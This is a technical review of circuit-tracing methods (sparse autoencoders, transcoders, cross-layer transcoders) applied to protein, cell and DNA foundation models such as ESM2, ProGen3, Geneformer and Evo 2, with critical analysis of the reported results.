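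Individual neurons are smaller units, but they often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions. Many researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to split the activations into features, and build circuits from those.

### Three ways to learn features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, give a standard version. For an activation vector $x$,

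$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has one number per feature, which measures how active that feature is. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature stands for. Training minimizes

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

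The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes total activity so most features stay at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features at each position.

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder has the same two steps but learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, so the first term of the loss becomes $\lVert \hat{x} - \text{MLP}(x) \rVert^2$. Researchers can then replace the model's MLPs with transcoders to build a replacement model.

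In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer also help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of later layers. The reconstruction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,m \to \ell}\, z^{m} + b^{\ell}$$

where $z^m$ holds the feature activations of layer $m$. Transcoder circuits come from research on text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced them in language models in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues did so with cross-layer transcoders in 2025.

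### Tracing a circuit, and the problem of attention

With sparse autoencoders, researchers ablate or patch a feature and measure what happens to later ones, much as they would with heads. With transcoders, they can read many of the connections from the weights. If feature $i$ writes in direction $d_i$ and a later feature $j$ reads from direction $e_j$, then $i$ contributes

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

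to the input of $j$ at the same position. For example, if feature $i$ has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1. The dot product is the same for every input, so only the activation has to be measured again. To trace a circuit, a researcher starts from a feature near the output, keeps its largest contributors, and repeats the process for each of those.

Features at other positions can contribute only through attention. If a head attends from position $t$ to position $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$, the contribution through that head is

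$$z_i(x_s)\, A_{ts}\, \big(e_j \cdot W_O W_V\, d_i\big)$$

Tracing features through an attention head with its attention weights fixed shows what information the head moved, which a map of heads leaves out. But because the weights are fixed, the trace can't explain why the head attended to a particular position. In GPT-2 small, such a trace could show the name mover heads copying "Mary" but miss the S-inhibition heads, which make them attend to "Mary" rather than "John". For a repeated protein segment, it could miss how the model finds the matching position.

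### ProtoMech

In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on ESM2-8M, the small model in which Jedryszek and Crook studied methionine. Their system, ProtoMech, has 3,200 features in each of the model's six layers, of which 16 per layer can be active at any position.

Tsui and colleagues trained small additional models, called probes, on the output of ESM2-8M's last MLP, then checked how well the probes worked when ProtoMech supplied that output instead. Some probes recognised protein families, and others predicted how mutations affect a protein's function, as measured in 12 sets of laboratory experiments. For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer. They did not test whether ProtoMech reproduces ESM2-8M's own predictions of amino acids.

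| | Original model | ProtoMech, all features | ProtoMech circuit | Per-layer transcoders, all features | Per-layer circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Effects of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

With all its features, ProtoMech recovered 89 percent of the original score on families and 82 percent on mutations. The circuits used less than 1 percent of the features and recovered 79 percent on families, with an average of 150 features, and 74 percent on mutations, with an average of 167. The advantage over per-layer transcoders was large for families and small for mutations.

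The circuit scores partly reflect a stopping rule. Tsui and colleagues ranked features by a gradient estimate, added them 32 at a time, and stopped once a circuit reached 70 percent of the original score or matched the full replacement model. A stricter target would have produced larger circuits. The 1 percent figure is also less striking because at most 96 of the 19,200 features, or 0.5 percent, can be active at any one position.

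A more serious limitation is that these replacement models received the true output of every attention head. Those heads took the original MLPs' output as input, so the results of the original computation kept entering the replacement. Performance fell substantially when the heads received ProtoMech's reconstructions instead. Most of the features in the circuits were in the final layers, where they could simply use the original heads' output. The 89 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that ProtoMech explains 89 percent of how ESM2-8M recognises a protein family.

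ProtoMech's circuits did slightly better than the original model on families where the original scored below 0.5 (0.43 compared with 0.39). Tsui and colleagues also suggest that this is because ProtoMech removes noise, but choosing the families where one model did worst favours any other model whose errors are partly independent. Selecting the families where ProtoMech did worst would probably make the original model look better.

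### Designing proteins with a circuit

To test whether the features affect the model's output, Tsui and colleagues set some of a circuit's features to high values while ESM2-8M processed a natural protein. They then used the model's new amino acid predictions to choose up to five mutations. They scored the resulting proteins with a neural network trained on laboratory data instead of synthesizing and testing them.

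ProtoMech beat the per-layer transcoders in 71 percent of 28 comparisons. These comparisons covered only seven proteins, each scored on four overlapping measures, such as the best score and the average of the top tenth. ProtoMech lost on all four measures for green fluorescent protein. It also had an easier setup, because it used the original model's activations at every layer and the per-layer transcoders did not. When both methods received only the true attention outputs, ProtoMech won 61 percent of the comparisons.

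Both methods did far better than random mutations, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Tsui and colleagues used their probes to pick the 50 most promising steered proteins but picked the 50 random ones without this filter. The probes and the scoring network shared a design and were fitted to data from the same experiments, so the filter alone would have raised the scores. Applying the same filter to the random proteins would show how much the steering itself achieved.

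### A model that writes proteins

*Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to ProGen3, which generates protein sequences from left to right and can also fill gaps. Their system, ProGenMech, uses a version of ProGen3 with 112 million parameters and has 4,608 features in each of ten layers, with 64 active per layer at any position.

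For the main test, they gave the replacement model the first 80 percent of a natural protein and had it write the rest. The original ProGen3 then scored the result by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower for sequences that ProGen3 finds more probable. ProGen3's own sequences averaged 2.00 and ProGenMech's averaged 2.50. Tsui and colleagues convert the difference into a recovery of likelihood:

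$$e^{\,2.00 - 2.50} \approx 0.61$$

The reported recovery is about 60 percent, and circuits with less than 2 percent of the features reached 58 percent. However, a random sequence could still score up to 37 percent on this scale, because with 20 amino acids to choose from, its average negative log-likelihood is at least 3.00. ProGenMech's lead over per-layer transcoders, which averaged 2.57, was also small.

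The method did better at ranking mutations. ProGen3's scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with laboratory measurements. ProGenMech's had 0.28, recovering 95 percent of the correlation, and circuits with 0.6 percent of the features recovered 80 percent. Because ProGen3's own correlation is weak, these results don't show that the circuits capture much of what determines a protein's function.

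ProGenMech, the per-layer transcoders and ProGen3 itself all scored about 2.9 on filling gaps. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to the small ProGen3 being poor at the task. If so, matching its score is weak evidence of how good a replacement is. Steering also failed, as the steered sequences scored about the same as unsteered ones, and the generated parts of both were too repetitive to pass the researchers' quality filter.

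ProGen3 also sends each position through only some of several subnetworks, called experts. ProGenMech treats all the experts in a layer as a single function, so its circuits can't show which experts processed a given position or why the model routed the position to them.

### What the missing performance could contain

The missing part can look small or large depending on the scale. Hosokawa and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders on a version of C2S, a Pythia language model further trained to read cells as lists of gene names. The original model's loss was 2.48. It rose to 4.63 when transcoders replaced the MLPs and to 12.67 when the MLPs were removed. The transcoders therefore closed 79 percent of the gap between the model without MLPs and the original, but the remaining increase of 2.15 in the loss means that the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of almost nine.

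A transcoder with a limited number of active features will tend to learn common patterns, because those reduce its training loss the most. The missing part may therefore include rare patterns that matter a great deal for a few proteins. The average could be 89 percent even if most protein families are explained well and some are not explained at all.

Researchers can make a replacement model match the original exactly by adding the transcoder's reconstruction error back in. Tsui and colleagues did this after every MLP in ESM2-8M for their circuit diagrams of individual proteins, and they also kept the attention patterns fixed. The replacement then gives the same output as ESM2-8M on that protein, however bad the transcoder is. This lets researchers trace the features' contributions in context, but the match isn't evidence that the features explain the prediction, because the error terms may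 account for much of it.

### How ESM-2 predicts which amino acids touch

*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, by Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, shows how much an error term can contribute to a contact-prediction circuit. They looked for the features that the prediction depends on, whereas Thorstenson read contacts from attention heads.

The researchers found unusually good pairs of inputs for patching. With most of a protein hidden, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 can fail to predict the contacts between two distant segments until a few more amino acids are revealed. For the enzyme MetXA, revealing two more raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58. For TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86. The inputs in each pair differ only in those amino acids, which avoids much of the difficulty of inventing a counterfactual.

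Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on eight of the model's layers and patched each feature at each position. They needed 2,401 feature-position pairs to keep 70 percent of MetXA's score, and 1,801 for TOP2. These are 0.022 and 0.015 percent of all pairs, but the absolute numbers are more informative because most features are inactive at most positions.

They then studied a few layers separately and labelled the important features by hand. In layer 4, many features responded to short patterns called motifs. One feature was active two positions before an isoleucine, and it switched on in MetXA only when the isoleucine at position 133 became visible. In later layers, many features responded to domains, the larger units that recur across families of proteins. Path patching showed that some motif features affect contact prediction through the domain features. This supports a two-step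 account in which ESM-2 detects a few local patterns and uses them to help identify the kind of protein.

The account leaves out a lot. For MetXA, 316 of the 1,580 links tested made up about three quarters of the total effect, but only 28 of those 316 joined two labelled features. The labelled motif features accounted for 35 percent of what layer 4's features had to explain, and the labelled domain features for 47 percent in layer 8.

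In layer 8 of TOP2, most of the information was carried by the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the part that the features miss. When Nainani and colleagues gave every feature in that layer its value from the failed prediction and left only the error intact, the score was still 0.59, about 70 percent of the original.

For MetXA, layer 8 features labeled with domains the protein doesn't have mattered about four times as much as features labeled with its own. Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 compares related folds. The labels may instead be too specific, with the features responding to a smaller pattern that MetXA shares with proteins that have those domains. Testing more than two proteins would help distinguish these explanations, as would altering the shared patterns without changing the domain.

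### Feature atlases of cell models

Cell models also have many features that match known biology. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov trained autoencoders on every layer of two cell models and obtained 82,525 active features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. The autoencoders captured 77 to 85 percent of the variance in Geneformer's activations and 86 to 94 percent in scGPT's. About 52 percent of Geneformer's features and 31 percent of scGPT's matched at least one entry in five databases of related genes, such as genes involved in cell division or DNA repair.

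Ablating 50 well-annotated features in Geneformer, one at a time, typically changed the output for genes in the feature's category 2.4 times as much as for other genes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each feature's category came from the genes on which it is most active, and removing a feature has the most effect where it is active. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, but Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same activity level in that test, which probably disrupted the model.

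To look for gene regulation, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells from the CRISPRi experiments, each with one gene silenced, and recorded which features differed from those in untreated cells. Of 100 silenced genes, 92 changed at least one feature. But the changed features matched a transcription factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors. Training the autoencoders on cells from several tissues raised this to 5 of 48.

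Kendiukhov infers from the small improvement that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not the autoencoders. The numbers are too small to establish that. None of the original three factors was among the later five, so chance may have determined which ones passed. Silencing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which gives few opportunities to match a list of targets, and the database of targets is incomplete. The result is consistent with the weak evidence for regulation in Geneformer's attention, but a model that encodes some regulatory information might have failed this test too.

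Features in C2S were harder to connect to biology. Hosokawa and colleagues examined 20 at random and judged that 7 responded to particular genes or gene families. Many of the others responded to fragments of names, such as the "OCK" in ROCK1 and ROCK2, because C2S splits gene names as if they were English words. When C2S identified a cell from the lining of an artery, the traced circuit included three genes typical of such cells, but also many features for the wording of the prompt.

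### Tracing effects between features in cells

An atlas lists features without showing how they affect one another. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ablated 120 well-annotated features in four layers of Geneformer, one at a time, and measured the effect on every feature in the later layers across 200 cells. An effect counted as a connection if it was at least half a standard deviation and had a consistent direction. This gave 52,116 connections, and adding scGPT and two variations on the Geneformer experiment brought the total to 96,892.

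For 80 percent of the connections in Geneformer, removing the earlier feature lowered the later feature's activation. These connections are excitatory in the usual sense, since the earlier feature supports the later one, but the paper calls them inhibitory.

Some chains resemble textbook biology, such as a path from DNA damage to a halt in cell division. In both Geneformer and scGPT, when both features in a connected pair had annotations, they shared at least one 53 percent of the time. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance but gives no figure for unconnected pairs. Many of the connected pairs shown as examples share more than 100 annotations, so well-annotated features might often share one even if neither affected the other.

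The share also depended on the autoencoder. Using autoencoders trained on several tissues raised it to 69 percent, and then changing the cells made almost no difference. Kendiukhov concludes that this coherence comes from the features and not from the cells. It could equally come from how the features were labeled.

As a harder test, Kendiukhov turned the connections into predictions about pairs of genes and checked them against the CRISPRi laboratory data. The predictions had the right direction 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The correlation with the size of the change was 0.038. Of 599 silenced genes, 6 percent had significantly more of their predicted targets among the genes that responded than expected, at a threshold that about 5 percent would pass by chance.

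### Hubs and redundancy in Geneformer

Tracing only well-annotated features could give a misleading picture of the network, so Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 features that were active often enough in layer 5 of Geneformer, measuring their effects on three later layers in 20 cells. This produced 1,393,850 connections. The median feature had 284, while 72 features, or 1.8 percent, had more than 1,000.

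These hubs are less dominant than that suggests. Judging from the counts for the top 20, all 72 together must account for only about 6 to 7 percent of connections. Eight of the top 20 (40 percent) had no annotation, compared with 46 percent of all traced features, so the top hubs were slightly better annotated than average. This does not support Kendiukhov's reading of the eight as a sign that important features tend to be missing from the databases. A search limited to annotated features would still have missed those eight hubs.

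The evidence for heavy redundancy comes from ablating related features together. For features A, B and C, Kendiukhov calculated

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

where $d$ is an effect divided by its standard deviation. A ratio below 1 means that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. It averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway, which Kendiukhov interprets as redundancy that deepens as more features are involved.

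A simpler explanation may be the way $d$ is calculated. If it divides the mean change by the standard deviation of that change, the ratio will fall below 1 even when effects add up perfectly. Suppose each ablation changes a later feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the variations are independent. Ablating both features changes it by 2 on average, but the standard deviation rises to 1.41, so $d$ is 1.41 and the ratio is 0.71.

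| Features ablated together | Reported ratio | Ratio if independent effects add up |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Three from one pathway | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Three from different pathways | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The figures are close enough to cast doubt on the interpretation. Features from different pathways also look at least as redundant as features from the same pathway, which is odd. Reporting the raw changes, before any division, would settle the matter. Geneformer may well be redundant, as text models often are, but these ratios are not strong evidence for it.

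### DNA models

The text template is harder to apply to DNA models because some of them are only partly transformers. Evo 2, which processes and generates genome sequences, combines attention layers with convolutions, which move information between positions using learned filters instead of attention weights. Researchers could look for induction heads in Evo 2's attention layers, but a convolution might perform the same function, and they would miss it if they searched only the heads.

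Hosokawa and colleagues cite an analysis of Evo 2's features, not its circuits, as evidence on its internal workings. Evo 2's developers trained a sparse autoencoder and found features for meaningful parts of the genome, including the boundaries between introns, the stretches of a gene that cells cut out, and exons, the stretches they keep. The analysis identifies some of what Evo 2 represents, but not how the model computes these representations or what it uses them for. Hosokawa and colleagues mention no circuit-level study of a DNA model in their review of related work.

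Much of the procedure for finding circuits should still work in biological models. Activation patching works on the output of any layer, and DNA is easy to edit one letter at a time. A transcoder can replace an MLP in Evo 2 as it would in a transformer. Like attention, Evo 2's convolutions would need their own rule for tracing a feature from one position to another.

### Biology as an outside check

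Biology appears to have an advantage over text for studying circuits. Databases record which parts of a protein bind other molecules, and experiments show what happens when a gene is silenced. There is no comparable record of the correct method for a text task such as working out who received a drink from John.

These records are most useful for checking what a feature responds to. Nainani and colleagues labelled 23 domain features from a few examples each, then tested the labels on a much larger set of proteins. Eighteen features separated proteins with the domain from those without it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. The other five did worse, which shows that the test could expose a bad label.

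A match between a whole circuit and known biology is easier to obtain because the databases are large, the circuits contain many features, and researchers choose which examples to show. In one ProtoMech example, a mutation that removes a tryptophan and stops a protein from binding also switches off the features that respond to tryptophan. Tsui and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit detects the loss of the binding site, but those features would switch off whether or not the mutation affected binding.

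Laboratory results mainly test whether a model represents biology accurately. To test whether a circuit correctly describes the model, researchers still have to intervene on the model. Kendiukhov's connections predict the effects of silencing genes poorly, but they could still be an accurate description of Geneformer if the model has learned little about gene regulation. Conversely, a circuit could match biology because the researcher selected familiar features, even if the model relies on others. Nainani and colleagues say explicitly that their links describe ESM-2 and not biochemistry.

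The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. In ProGenMech's circuit for the signalling protein GRB2, a mutation known to weaken binding reduced the contribution of a binding-site feature by about 57 percent, and a beneficial mutation increased the contribution of a feature linked to stability by more than 58 percent. These two mutations were hand-picked, but the laboratory dataset covers 1,034 single mutations of that part of GRB2. Researchers could fix the feature labels in advance, predict which feature each mutation should affect, and then ablate that feature to see whether ProGen3's score for the mutation changes as predicted.
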